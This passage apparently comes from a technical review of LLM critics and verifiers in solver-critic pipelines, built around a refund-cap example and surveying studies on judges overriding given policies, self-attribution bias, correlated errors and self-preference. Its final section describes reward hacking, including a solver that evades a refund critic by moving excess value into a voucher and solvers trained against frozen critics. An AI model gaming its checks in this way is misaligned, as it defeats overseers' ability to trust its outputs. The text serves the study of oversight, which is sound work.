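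Two further tests suggest that the models understood the altered policies. In one, only mentions of ball sports counted as unsafe, a rule about which the models presumably had no prior bias. Most applied it without error, but the Claude models and the small model Tiny Aya misjudged 15% to 45% of the dangerous requests unrelated to sport. In the other, Alloula and colleagues kept the two altered policies but replaced the labels "safe" and "unsafe" with "class 1" and "class 2". The number of changed verdicts more than doubled but still fell short of the target.

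This suggests a simple precaution for the refund pipeline: the prompt can ask the critic for the refund amount, the cap and which of the two is larger. If it asks whether the refund is "acceptable" instead, the critic may be more likely to apply its own standard of fairness. Alloula and colleagues didn't test numerical limits, so the operator would have to use a swap test to check whether the precaution helps.

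Weng and colleagues obtained much more encouraging results when they changed how strict the policy was. The strict and lenient versions covered the same risks, but the strict one prohibited any violation and the lenient one prohibited only clear and significant violations. Each model judged 200 records under both versions.

| Critic | Verdicts that changed | From unsafe to safe | From safe to unsafe |
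|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 70.5% | 141 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 61.5% | 122 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.0% | 118 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.0% | 70 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 32.0% | 64 | 0 |

Nearly every change was in the right direction, which is strong evidence that the models responded to the policy. It is harder to judge whether they changed the right number of verdicts. Human annotators had labelled each record under a strict and a lenient standard, and Weng and colleagues chose half of their main sample from records where the two labels differed. If the 200 records had the same mix, and the written policies matched the annotators' standards, about half of the verdicts should have changed. In that case, DeepSeek-V3.2 became too lenient on at least 41 records, and Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed too strict on at least 36.

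The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because they involve different kinds of instruction. A model can follow a request to be more lenient without changing its idea of harm, but a policy that calls a plea for help unsafe contradicts that idea. Similarly, a critic might respond to "be strict about refunds" but not change its refund threshold from 50 dollars to exactly 30.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports even lower figures for outright reversals. In its test on 1,000 medical conversations from HealthBench, the answer stayed the same and the grading criterion changed to its opposite. The verdict reversed in only 16.8% of pairs with Gemma and 32.2% with LLaMA. A judge that tossed a coin for each verdict would have reversed half of them. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria, so some may not have been exact opposites despite a manual check.

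Critics also override facts they are given. A grader of quiz answers usually receives a reference answer and must mark whether a candidate's answer matches it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced the references with wrong answers of the same type, such as a different person's name. On a set of science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Half of the answers matched the reference and half didn't, so a grader that gave every answer the same mark would have scored 50%. Across the models, the most serious errors were rejections of answers that matched the replacement reference.

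When the replacement matched what the model believed, accuracy hardly fell. The models could therefore do the comparison but tended to favor their own knowledge. Detailed instructions, worked examples and prompts to reason step by step didn't solve the problem. Newer reasoning models did much better. GPT-5's accuracy fell by at most 2.8 percentage points on any of the four question sets. On the science questions, Qwen3-30B's fell by 13.8 points with its reasoning mode and 49.3 without it. Facts may be easier to set aside than safety training, since the judges that Alloula and colleagues tested made few of the required changes on average, even though they included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

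A refund cap probably meets less resistance than either. Training gives a model no particular reason to favor a cap of 50 dollars over one of 30, and models can use information that their training didn't cover. When Alloula and colleagues explained slang that had appeared after the models' training, average F1 rose by 0.06. But a model may have learned that a customer with a broken kettle deserves a full refund, which would conflict with a low cap. None of these experiments changed a numerical limit while keeping the output fixed, so the evidence for caps is indirect.

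### Rules that leave the verdict open

Sometimes the critic can't follow the parameters because they don't settle the case. Suppose clause 7 promises a full refund for faulty goods, but refunds are capped at 50 dollars and a customer returns a faulty kettle that cost 65. The critic must choose which rule prevails, and it may then appear to be just following the rule it cites.

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) examines such choices with pairs of answers scored on five yes-or-no criteria. An explicit rule allowed the judge to prefer an answer only if it did at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one. If each answer won on some criterion, neither qualified. Judges still chose a winner in many of these cases. In all 577 cases where they made the same unsupported choice after the answers were swapped, they had picked the answer that won on more criteria, a method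 the instructions had ruled out. An operator who wants the cap to outrank clause 7 should therefore say so, give an example, and then test cases where the two conflict.

Ambiguity doesn't explain all unstable verdicts. Of the verdict changes Weng and colleagues observed, between 18% and 43% were on records where the strict and lenient human labels agreed and the rewritten policy meant the same as the original.

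Critics may also let one rule influence their verdict on another. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, Hu and colleagues found that model judges often used their own interpretation of a criterion instead of the one in the prompt, and confused separate criteria such as fluency and relevance. Feuer and colleagues later found that judges weighted criteria unequally without being told to. A critic checking refund replies might overlook an amount slightly over the cap because the message is courteous. The swap test can detect this if the operator runs it once with a courteous message and once with a curt one that offers the same amount.

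### Reviewing work in the same conversation

Even with the same rubric, a critic's judgement can depend on where the output appears in its conversation. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested this with code patches for real software issues from the SWE-bench benchmark. They picked issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be common. A model wrote a patch for each issue and then rated the patch's correctness on a ten-point scale. The benchmark's tests determined which patches worked.

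Khullar and colleagues used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to measure how well the ratings separated working patches from failing ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counted as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random ratings would give 0.5.

| How GPT-5 saw its own patch | AUROC | Pairs ranked wrongly |
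|---|---|---|
| In a user's message, in a new conversation | 0.99 | 1 in 100 |
| As its own earlier turn in the conversation | 0.92 | 8 in 100 |
| In the same response as the rating | 0.89 | 11 in 100 |

Ratings rose more for failing patches than for working ones, so a critic with a fixed pass mark would accept more faulty code. *Self-Refine* and similar loops keep the drafts in the reviewing model's context, which makes them susceptible to this effect.

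Telling the model that it wrote the code makes little difference to its ratings. Khullar and colleagues tested this on a separate set of insecure patches, all placed in a user's message. The average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Removing the solver's name from the critic's prompt is therefore unlikely to help much, but moving the output to a new conversation may help.

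The effect is also easy to miss in testing. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even if the patches appeared as its own turns. An operator who tests a critic on stored examples from elsewhere could record that figure and then get a less reliable critic in use. The comparison isn't perfect, because the rating model changed along with the authorship. (Whether critics are more lenient towards their own model's errors in a new conversation is a separate question.)

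An AUROC of 0.99 is very high for a critic that only reads the code, and accuracy may have less room to fall on other tasks. Khullar and colleagues also kept the rubric fixed, so they measured the critic's accuracy, not whether it would apply a changed parameter. Running the swap test twice, once with the reply in a user's message and once with it in an earlier turn, would show whether the placement also weakens the effect of the cap.

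### What a fresh conversation gains and loses

Cross-Context Review, Song's experiment with planted errors, takes separation further by giving the fresh reviewer only the finished text and a general review prompt. The fresh reviewer's only statistically secure advantage was over a second review in the original conversation (*p* = 0.004). It found 27.1% of the planted errors, and 31.5% of its objections were correct, compared with 22.7% and 21.0% for the repeated review. Compared with a single review in the original conversation, the fresh reviewer made fewer unfounded objections but found slightly fewer errors. Song pointed out, when correcting an earlier version of the paper, that the fresh reviewer ranked first in only one of the three runs.

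Even the secure result has a language confound. The texts were in Korean. Reviewers in the original conversation wrote in Korean, while the fresh reviewers wrote in English. A model may reason better in English, but the automatic scoring compared its objections with Korean descriptions of the errors, which may have lowered the English reviews' scores, so the direction of any bias is unclear.

The most relevant comparison for an operator is between the two kinds of fresh reviewer. The one that also had the original instructions scored lower, though the difference fell just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057). It also found fewer omissions (13% against 19%), although knowing the request should help a reviewer find them. Song did not test that difference separately. An operator might be tempted to withhold the instructions because of these results.

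But a reviewer could often find the planted errors without seeing the instructions. One function treated Saturdays as working days, and one script named the wrong company as the creator of a technical standard. The five error types were factual mistakes, contradictions, poor fit with the intended setting, passages that could mislead the audience, and omissions. None was defined as a breach of a limit that the operator had set. The experiment could therefore measure how not seeing the instructions helps a reviewer, but it was poorly suited to measuring how this hurts the review.

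With a parameter, the loss is obvious, because a reviewer that hasn't seen the cap has no reason to reject a 65-dollar refund.

The operator can give the critic the rules without showing it the solver's conversation. The critic can start fresh with the customer's complaint, the finished reply and the current constraints, copied directly from the operator's settings rather than from the solver's summary. Song's reviewer with the original instructions comes closest to this arrangement, but those instructions were the whole request for the text, not a short list of limits. The operator can also add a separate, unprompted review by a reviewer that knows nothing about the request. This requires another model call, and that reviewer's approval would not show whether the reply stays within the cap.

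## Do solver and critic make the same mistakes?

A review in a new conversation still uses the same model. Suppose the shop's rule is "refunds are capped at 50 dollars", meaning 50 dollars per order, but the solver applies the cap to each item. A critic on the same model may read the rule the same way and accept a 90-dollar refund for two kettles in one order.

A trial with one solver and one critic can't show whether they make the same mistakes. If critic A accepts 70% of the violations by solver A, which runs on the same model, there are at least three possible reasons. Adding a solver and a critic that run on model B would distinguish these reasons, as these invented false acceptance rates illustrate.

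| Explanation | Critic A on solver A | Critic B on solver A | Critic A on solver B | Critic B on solver B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critic A is lenient | 70% | 40% | 70% | 40% |
| Solver A's violations are hard to spot | 70% | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Each critic shares its own model's errors | 70% | 40% | 40% | 70% |

The first column of figures is the same in every row. An operator who has chosen solver A needs only the first two columns to choose a critic, but all four to tell a lenient critic from one that shares the solver's errors.

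### The Verification Mirage

The most thorough experiment of this kind is in *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It tested six small vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on five sets of questions about medical images, such as which part of the body an image showed or where a finding was.

Each model first reviewed its own answers in a new conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. In 27 of the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the false acceptance rate was higher than the false rejection rate.

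Jin and colleagues then had each of the six models review the wrong answers from all six, which gave 122,364 verdicts on 20,394 answers. Every review used the same prompt, which didn't identify the model that wrote the answer. Because all the answers were wrong, any acceptance was an error.

They analysed the verdicts using odds, which are *p* / (1 − *p*) for an acceptance rate *p*. An odds ratio is one odds divided by another. A critic that accepts 75% of its own wrong answers (odds of 3) and 50% of other models' wrong answers (odds of 1) has an odds ratio of 3, although the first acceptance rate is only 1.5 times the second.

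The regression behind the results predicts the logarithm of the odds as a sum:

log odds of acceptance = critic + solver + dataset + own + question terms

The critic term measures how lenient a critic is toward all solvers, and the solver term how hard a solver's errors are to spot. The "own" term applies only when the critic and solver are the same model, and it has a separate value for each critic. The question terms account for questions and answers that are unusually easy to accept, and for critics that have trouble with particular questions. Raising *e* to the power of the "own" term gives the odds ratio for own-error acceptance.

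| Critic | Odds ratio for its own errors | 95% confidence interval | Own errors accepted if it accepts 50% of others' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lingshu-7B | 2.32 | 2.06 to 2.62 | 70% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2.37 | 2.11 to 2.67 | 70% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.17 | 2.81 to 3.58 | 76% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 4.36 | 3.63 to 5.25 | 81% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 5.38 | 4.68 to 6.19 | 84% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 8.53 | 7.37 to 9.87 | 90% |

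The last column shows what each ratio implies for a single question where the critic has a 50% chance of accepting another model's error. The gap is usually smaller when averaged over many questions.

All six critics were clearly more lenient towards their own wrong answers. But they might have been equally lenient towards their own correct answers, so Jin and colleagues ran a second test on 1,200 answers, half of them correct. On average, critics accepted their own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and their own correct answers 10.5 points more often than other models' correct ones. The difference between these two gaps is 7.1 points (95% confidence interval 2.2 to 12.0), but much of it comes from Gemma-4-E4B, and the other five models average 3.3 points.

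More than half of the effect therefore also appears when the critic's own answer is right. This could happen even if critics don't favor their own work. A critic that reviews an answer by re-solving the problem and comparing the results will usually agree with itself, whether or not it is right.

### Solving the problem again

Jin and colleagues tested this by having models answer the questions again without seeing their first answers. In 79.0% of cases where the first answer was wrong, the second repeated it or was compatible with it. In a more detailed count of 1,503 wrong answers, the figure was 75.7%, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. Only 8.3% of the second answers in that count were right. Hiding the solver's answer from the critic therefore keeps it from influencing the critic, but most of the errors remain.

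The critics also relied less on the images than one would expect. When Jin and colleagues replaced the image with the most similar one from the same dataset, the critics still accepted 74.3% of the wrong answers they had accepted before, and 79.6% of the right ones. (The new image may sometimes have shown the same finding.)

When the same model served as solver and critic in a five-round loop, 66.9% to 96.0% of the initially wrong answers ended up wrong and accepted, depending on the dataset. The loop corrected only 1.5% to 5.9% of them. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

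Some of that fall may come from the revision prompt, which asked the solver for "a corrected answer" even when the critic had accepted the previous one. Jin and colleagues also didn't run the loop with a different model as the critic. A critic that accepts too many wrong answers from any model would also let errors persist, so their results can't separate that effect from a critic accepting its own model's errors.

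### MirageCheck

The proposed remedy, MirageCheck, uses the same model for every step but controls the input it receives at each one. MirageCheck reviews only answers that the critic has already accepted.

1. In a new conversation, the model answers the question again without seeing the accepted answer. This produces a rival answer.
2. In the Contrast step, the model sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question about what in the image would tell them apart.
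3. In the Measure step, the model sees the image and the neutral question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. In the Bind step, the model sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without knowing which was accepted. It picks the answer that the observation supports.
5. If it picks the original answer, the acceptance stands. Otherwise MirageCheck withdraws it.

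The rival answer only determines what the model should look for, and doesn't count as a vote against the original. Jin and colleagues compared the method with SGV, an existing method in which the critic describes the relevant evidence in the image before it sees the answer. The table gives averages over the six models. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected, so a critic that decides at random scores 50%. The false rejection rates can be calculated from the other two columns.

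| Method | False acceptance | False rejection | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review | 71.0% | 18.6% | 55.2% |
| SGV | 59.4% | 26.1% | 57.3% |
| MirageCheck | 44.8% | 35.5% | 59.8% |

The paper's abstract gives the improvement over SGV as "14.6 percentage". This means percentage points, since false acceptance falls from 59.4% to 44.8%, a relative reduction of about 25%. A second table, averaged by dataset, shows false acceptance falling from 58.9% to 39.5%, which is 19.4 points or 33%. Both tables average the same 30 combinations of model and dataset, so they should agree, and Jin and colleagues don't explain why they don't. The smaller figure is probably safer to use, because its table also reproduces the 71.0% for ordinary review.

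In both tables, MirageCheck catches many more errors than ordinary review. But it also rejects more than a third of the right answers, compared with less than a fifth for ordinary review, and it is still a weak critic. In the five-round loop, it kept accuracy at 41.3%, almost exactly where it had started, whereas ordinary review had lowered it.

Extra computation doesn't explain the reduction in false acceptances. MirageCheck makes about nine model calls per answer, but in one test it accepted 56% of wrong answers, while a majority vote over nine ordinary reviews accepted 76%. The five steps don't fully explain the reduction either, because a simpler rule achieved part of it. On one dataset, withdrawing acceptance whenever a new answer disagreed with the accepted one lowered false acceptance from 72.5% to 64.9%, while MirageCheck lowered it to 40.3%. If the rival answer usually repeats the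 original error, the Contrast step should often have nothing to contrast, so MirageCheck must be finding disagreements that the simpler rule did not count.

A text pipeline could separate the steps in the same way. One call could list everything of value that a reply promises, without seeing the $50 cap, and a later call or a program could compare the total with the cap. Jin and colleagues didn't test anything like this.

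### From medical images to text

The acceptance rates from this study should not be applied to refund replies, because the models were small (roughly four to eight billion parameters) and medical images were especially hard for them. In a smaller comparison, five models of this size accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones.

Another test in the study shows how limited these critics were. Jin and colleagues asked them to check statements about whether the centre of a marked box was in the left or right half of an image, or in the upper or lower half, and gave them the exact coordinate needed to decide. Only 60.4% of the readable verdicts were right. Comparing a given coordinate with the midpoint is much like comparing a refund with a cap, and because these critics got it wrong so often, their results are little evidence of how a stronger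 model would do.

The finding that critics are more lenient towards their own model's errors may hold more widely. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this on nine text tasks, including sudoku, mathematics and general knowledge, using open models of up to 72 billion parameters. They compared how critics performed on answers from their own model, from other models in the same family, and from other families. They measured verifier gain, which is the generation–verification gap described earlier, meaning how much review lowers the share of wrong answers.

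Gains were smallest when models reviewed their own answers and largest when they reviewed answers from other model families. Models that were better at solving the tasks accepted more wrong answers from themselves and their own family, but slightly fewer from other families. Lu and colleagues also compared models' solutions using a numerical representation of the text, and found that critics accepted more wrong answers from solvers whose solutions resembled their own.

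This fits the results on medical images, but the comparison is less well controlled because it averages over solvers without a solver term like the one in the regression above. When a strong model reviews other families, many of the solvers are weaker than it is, and their errors are easier to spot. The few errors it makes itself are likely to be hard to spot. Part of the apparent advantage of using a critic from a different family could therefore come from the weaker solvers, and an operator who replaces only the critic may gain less than these averages suggest.

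Lu and colleagues offer another explanation for the small gains from self-review. Qwen3 and DeepSeek models already check their work while solving, so a second review by the same model has fewer errors left to find. Phrases such as "let me check" appear in 96% of Qwen3 outputs and 73% of DeepSeek outputs, compared with 1% to 2% for Llama 3 and Qwen2.5.

Gains were also larger on logic puzzles and mathematics than on questions that depended on factual knowledge, which fits the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues found on trivia.

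### Errors shared across developers

If models from different companies make the same mistakes, an outside critic will help less. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. It uses the published answers of 71 models on the Helm leaderboard and 349 on a Hugging Face leaderboard.

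On Helm, pairs of models chose the same wrong option on 60% of the questions that both got wrong. They would have agreed on a third if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, which has more options per question, they agreed on 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Random choice is a low baseline because some wrong options are more plausible than others, to people as well as models.

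Suppose a critic answers each question itself and accepts the solver's answer only if the two match. If the critic also misses 60% of the questions the solver gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it will accept 36% of the solver's wrong answers. If its wrong answers were instead random picks among three wrong options, it would accept 20%.

According to a regression, two models on the Hugging Face leaderboard agreed 6.6 percentage points more often if they shared a developer and 7.6 points more often if they shared an architecture. On Helm, a shared developer added only 2.2 points, whereas two models that were both one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. Choosing a critic from another company would therefore have removed only a small part of the shared error on Helm.

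Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached a similar result with a measure called CAPA, which has the same form as Cohen's kappa:

κₚ = (*c*ₒ − *c*ₑ) / (1 − *c*ₑ)

Here *c*ₒ is the chance that two models give the same answer if each picks an option according to its own probabilities, averaged over all questions. The expected agreement, *c*ₑ, is the figure for two unrelated models of the same accuracy. With *n* options per question, and with *a*₁ and *a*₂ as the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option,

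*c*ₑ = *a*₁*a*₂ + (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) / (*n* − 1).

Simple agreement makes any two accurate models look alike, because they agree whenever both are right. CAPA (κₚ) corrects for this, and it counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. For example, if two models each have accuracy *a* = 0.8 on questions with four options, the agreement expected by chance, *c*ₑ, is 0.64 + 0.04 / 3 = 0.653. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κₚ is (0.8 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653) = 0.42.

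Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the free-text answers of 39 models without a reference answer. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to them, even after controlling for accuracy, with partial correlations between 0.35 and 0.65. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet Llama-3.1-70B did better on multiple-choice versions of the questions, scoring 51% to Qwen2.5-7B's 41%.

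These results are correlations, and the scores mix correct acceptances with false ones. Even so, they make it unsafe to assume that a critic is independent of the solver just because it has a different name.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of similar ability from different developers, and found that the more capable models made more similar mistakes. Errors in the reference answers might explain part of this trend and of the similar one Kim and colleagues found, because two accurate models that both give the true answer would be marked as making the same mistake. If the trend is real, it will become harder to find a strong critic that does not share a strong solver's errors.

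In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probabilities of 568 events whose outcomes were known. The models' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.77. Spiro compares this with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters and concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

The correlation is much weaker evidence than it looks. Spiro calculated each error as the forecast minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. Subtracting the same outcome from both models' forecasts makes their errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. For instance, suppose half the events happen, and two models give unrelated random forecasts with a standard deviation of 0.25. The variance of the outcomes is 0.25 and that of each forecast is 0.0625, so the errors have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.0625)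 = 0.8.

The real forecasts were better than random, so this example doesn't show what the correlation would have been without shared errors. All three models overestimated how often events would happen, by 7 to 14 points on average, which is a more direct sign of a common bias.

### Self-preference and the self-correction blind spot

Two other effects can make a critic lenient towards its own model's output. Distinguishing them from shared errors matters because they need different remedies.

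Self-preference is a model's tendency to favor its own text over other text of equal quality. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 compare summaries of news articles, and found that the models favored their own. Wataoka and colleagues also documented self-preference that year. It can occur even when there is no mistake to share, since two summaries may both be accurate and differ only in style.

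Panickssery and colleagues suspected that models favor their own texts because they recognise them. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from those of other models and people with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers trained models to be better or worse at recognising their own summaries, the models' preference for those summaries rose or fell too. In one of the study's two datasets, swapping the author labels made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 favor summaries falsely labelled as their own. The swap made no clear difference in the other dataset. Khullar and colleagues later found that naming the author hardly changed newer models' ratings of code.

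Jin and colleagues hid the name of each reply's author, but a critic could still have recognised its own style, so their experiment doesn't fully separate self-preference from shared error. The repeated answers in the re-solving test are better evidence of shared error, because the model could not see any text to recognise. Having another model reword the reply before the review might help if style were the main cause, but it would not correct a misread cap.

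*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) places the same error in either a user's message or the model's own unfinished response, then checks whether the model goes on to reach the right answer. The self-correction blind spot is the relative drop in success rate when the error is in the model's response instead of the user's message. A model that recovers from 60% of errors in a user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own response would have a blind spot of 67%.

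The blind spot averaged 64.5% across 14 models without built-in reasoning. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, so the models could often correct the mistake but did not do so unprompted. Reasoning models had a small blind spot or none. Tsui attributes the difference largely to training data, since ordinary instruction data contains hardly any examples of a writer noticing and correcting an error.

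Tsui had inserted these errors, and many were easy for the model to recognise. When Tsui put errors that models had made themselves in a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. No one had explicitly asked for a review, so a critic with a checklist might do better. A new conversation removes the blind spot, just as it reduces the self-attribution bias that Khullar and colleagues measured, but the low figures suggest that it still leaves most of a model's own errors undetected.

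### A strong relative or a weaker outsider

The critic doesn't always need to come from another developer. The arithmetic supports the view that a better critic from the solver's own model family can outperform a weaker one from another developer.

Suppose a strong critic accepts 20% of other models' violations (odds of 0.25), and its odds of accepting a violation by its own model are three times as high. It then accepts 0.75 / 1.75 = 43% of its own model's violations. A critic built on a different model that accepts 60% of any model's violations is still worse, although it has no bias towards the solver.

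The medical study contains a probable case of this. Phi-4-Multimodal accepted 46% of its own wrong answers, while HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted 92% of its own. Dividing HuatuoGPT-Vision's odds of acceptance by its odds ratio of 4.36 suggests that it would accept roughly 72% of other models' wrong answers. If so, an operator using Phi-4 as solver would release fewer wrong answers with Phi-4 as critic than with HuatuoGPT-Vision. The estimate is rough because it ignores differences between the solvers' errors. Phi-4 also rejects about 36% of its own right answers.

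On text tasks, Lu and colleagues found that models better at solving tasks were also more accurate critics, but they did not compare a strong critic related to the solver with a weak, unrelated one for the same solver. In the linear-programming trial by Ren and colleagues, the differences between a solver's own critic and an outside one on the hardest problems were too small to be conclusive.

An operator can find out whether the solver and critic in a particular pipeline make the same mistakes by giving each candidate critic the same replies from the actual solver. Using violations written by another model could make a critic related to the solver look better than it is.

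If every candidate critic accepts the same violation, the rule may be ambiguous. Any reader could take "refunds are capped at 50 dollars" to mean 50 dollars per item, and a critic from another developer is no more likely to guess that the shop meant 50 dollars per order. Adding "per order" to the rule would correct both the solver and the critic.

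## What happens when outputs are optimised to pass the critic

A critic that misses few violations in ordinary drafts may miss many more once the solver optimises its drafts to pass. Suppose the refund critic compares the amount field with the 50-dollar cap but doesn't check the message for promised compensation. It rejects a 65-dollar refund for exceeding the cap. The solver then writes 50 in the amount field and adds a 15-dollar voucher to the message. The critic accepts this draft, even though the customer still gets 65 dollars in total. Researchers call this reward hacking, where a system earns a good score by exploiting faults in the scoring.

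Revision has this effect one conversation at a time. A pipeline can also have the solver write many drafts and release the one the critic scores highest. Suppose, for illustration, that one draft in 100 contains the voucher trick, and that the critic scores these drafts above all others because they seem generous and within the cap. A pipeline that writes a single draft releases the trick 1% of the time. With ten drafts, the rate rises to 1 − 0.99¹⁰ = 9.6%, and with 100 drafts to 63%, although neither the solver nor the critic has changed.

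Training changes the solver itself, so the trick carries over to later tasks. Suppose the critic accepts 95% of drafts with the trick and 80% of compliant ones, and the operator repeatedly retrains the solver to imitate its accepted drafts. Each round multiplies the odds of a trick draft over a compliant one by 0.95 / 0.80, or about 1.19. A solver that began with one trick draft for every six compliant ones would write almost as many trick drafts as compliant ones after ten rounds. The earlier formulas for repeated rounds assume fixed error rates, so they would not predict this.

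### Revising until the critic accepts

Pan, He, Bowman and Feng raised this problem for models that revise their own work in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024). *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2025) later reported figures on repeated revision. Without review, Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model for programming, solved an average of 38.75% of the problems in three sets. One round of its own criticism raised this to 39.45%, but up to five rounds lowered it to 38.30%. On the easiest set, five rounds repaired programs for 3.8% of the problems and broke correct programs for 5.6%.

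The decline is small and isn't clear evidence of reward hacking. The loop stopped when the critic accepted a program, so the solver could only break a correct program after the critic had wrongly rejected it. The false passes in the Olympiad trials are closer to the voucher trick, because partial proofs met the verifier's standard of rigour without solving the problem.

### Training against a critic that doesn't change

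The evidence from training is stronger. *RLAC* (2025) describes a method that normally trains the solver and critic together, and also tests training only the solver, with the critic frozen. In the programming experiment, the critic proposed test cases it expected a program to fail. The share of the frozen critic's test cases that exposed a real error fell from 42.3% to 33.9% after three rounds of training the solver.

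A solver that makes fewer errors would also lower this figure, so the drop alone doesn't prove evasion. But when the critic kept learning, its rate stayed above 39% even though the solver improved more, reaching 93.3% on a set of short programming tasks, compared with 92.1% with the frozen critic. The frozen critic had also begun to produce slight variations of its earlier tests, which the solver could pass by simplifying its programs without fixing the bugs.

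In another experiment, the solver wrote short biographies and the critic named facts that were probably wrong. The solver trained against a frozen critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts than the one trained against a learning critic (82.5% versus 81.7%), partly because it wrote less. It stated 17.8 correct facts per biography, down from 19.6 before training, while the other solver stated 21.6. The frozen-critic solver's errors fell from 12.1 to 3.8, which was a real improvement, but the percentage doesn't show that it also stated fewer correct facts. A refund solver could similarly avoid violations by promising customers as little as possible.

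The most extreme case comes from Cieślak and Łubiński's *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (2026). They used a learned critic to help design 3D-printed engines. A design succeeds if it is feasible, which includes being printable, and its mass is close to a stated budget. An exact program checks both conditions and provides the ground truth. In one test, they trained a design generator, which was not a language model, on the critic's scores without limiting the values it could produce. It produced values far outside the permitted range, and when the program forced them back into range, the designs became solid blocks. The critic had scored these designs 0.9999 for feasibility, but only 1.8% were feasible.

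### When a better solver makes a critic look worse

The main result of Cieślak and Łubiński's study is that a critic can appear to fail after training even though it still checks its constraint well, which is almost the reverse of reward hacking.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, was trained on designs ranked by the critic. The share of feasible designs rose from 26% to 87%, and the share that met both conditions rose from 2.6% to 9.5%. Meanwhile, the critic's feasibility score became worse at separating designs that met both conditions from all the others, with its AUROC falling from 0.80 to 0.51, barely better than chance.

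The fall came from a change in the failures. Let *s* be the share of unsuccessful designs that are feasible but have the wrong mass. Then

AUROC = (1 − *s*) × *A*₁ + *s* × *A*₂,

where *A*₁ measures how well the feasibility score separates successful designs from infeasible ones, and *A*₂ how well it separates them from feasible designs with the wrong mass. A perfect feasibility check has *A*₁ = 1 and *A*₂ = 0.5, because it gives all feasible designs the same score. Its AUROC is therefore 1 − *s*/2. That is 0.83 when a third of the failures are feasible and 0.515 when 97% are. When Cieślak and Łubiński tested the critic directly on feasible and infeasible designs, its AUROC was still between 0.94 and 0.99.

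The same thing could happen to a critic that checks only the refund cap. If the solver learns to stay within the cap, most of the remaining bad replies will be too long or cite the wrong clause. The critic will approve them, correctly by its own rule, and its verdicts will seem unrelated to which replies are good.

An operator might respond by retraining the critic on recent outputs, but Cieślak and Łubiński found that this can make the critic less accurate. They tested critics on programs that process heart recordings and must stay within limits on delay, processor use and memory. The original critics separated compliant from non-compliant programs perfectly. After retraining on recent outputs labelled only by overall success, their AUROC on older outputs fell to about 0.9 for small neural networks and to 0.52–0.57 for critics built from decision trees. When the retrained critics filtered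 16 candidates, the share of selected programs that broke a limit rose by 1 to 6 percentage points.

Correct labels for the limits did not always help. In one of four settings, the AUROC still fell to 0.765 because the improved solver's outputs contained too few violations to learn from. Adding the old solver's outputs to the training data prevented this drop in all four settings.

These critics were small classifiers, and Cieślak and Łubiński did not retrain a language model as critic. An operator who only prompts a critic has no weights to retrain, but the same misleading figure could still lead them to replace a good critic or rewrite its prompt. They can avoid this by keeping old replies that exceeded the cap and testing the cap critic on them.

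### A good selector can be a poor training target

Cieślak and Łubiński also compared ways of combining the critic's mass and feasibility scores. One rule added 0.005 times the feasibility score to the mass score, a weight tuned to pick the best of 16 designs. Another removed designs the critic rated infeasible, then ranked the rest by mass. When used to choose among 16 designs, both rules captured roughly nine-tenths of the possible gain.

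They then used each rule to train the solver by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of outputs and makes the chosen one more likely relative to the rejected one. Of each 16 designs, the four ranked highest were used as chosen outputs and the four ranked lowest as rejected ones. With the same final selector, the solver trained with the tuned sum succeeded on 57.1% of tasks and the one trained with the filter on 75.8%.

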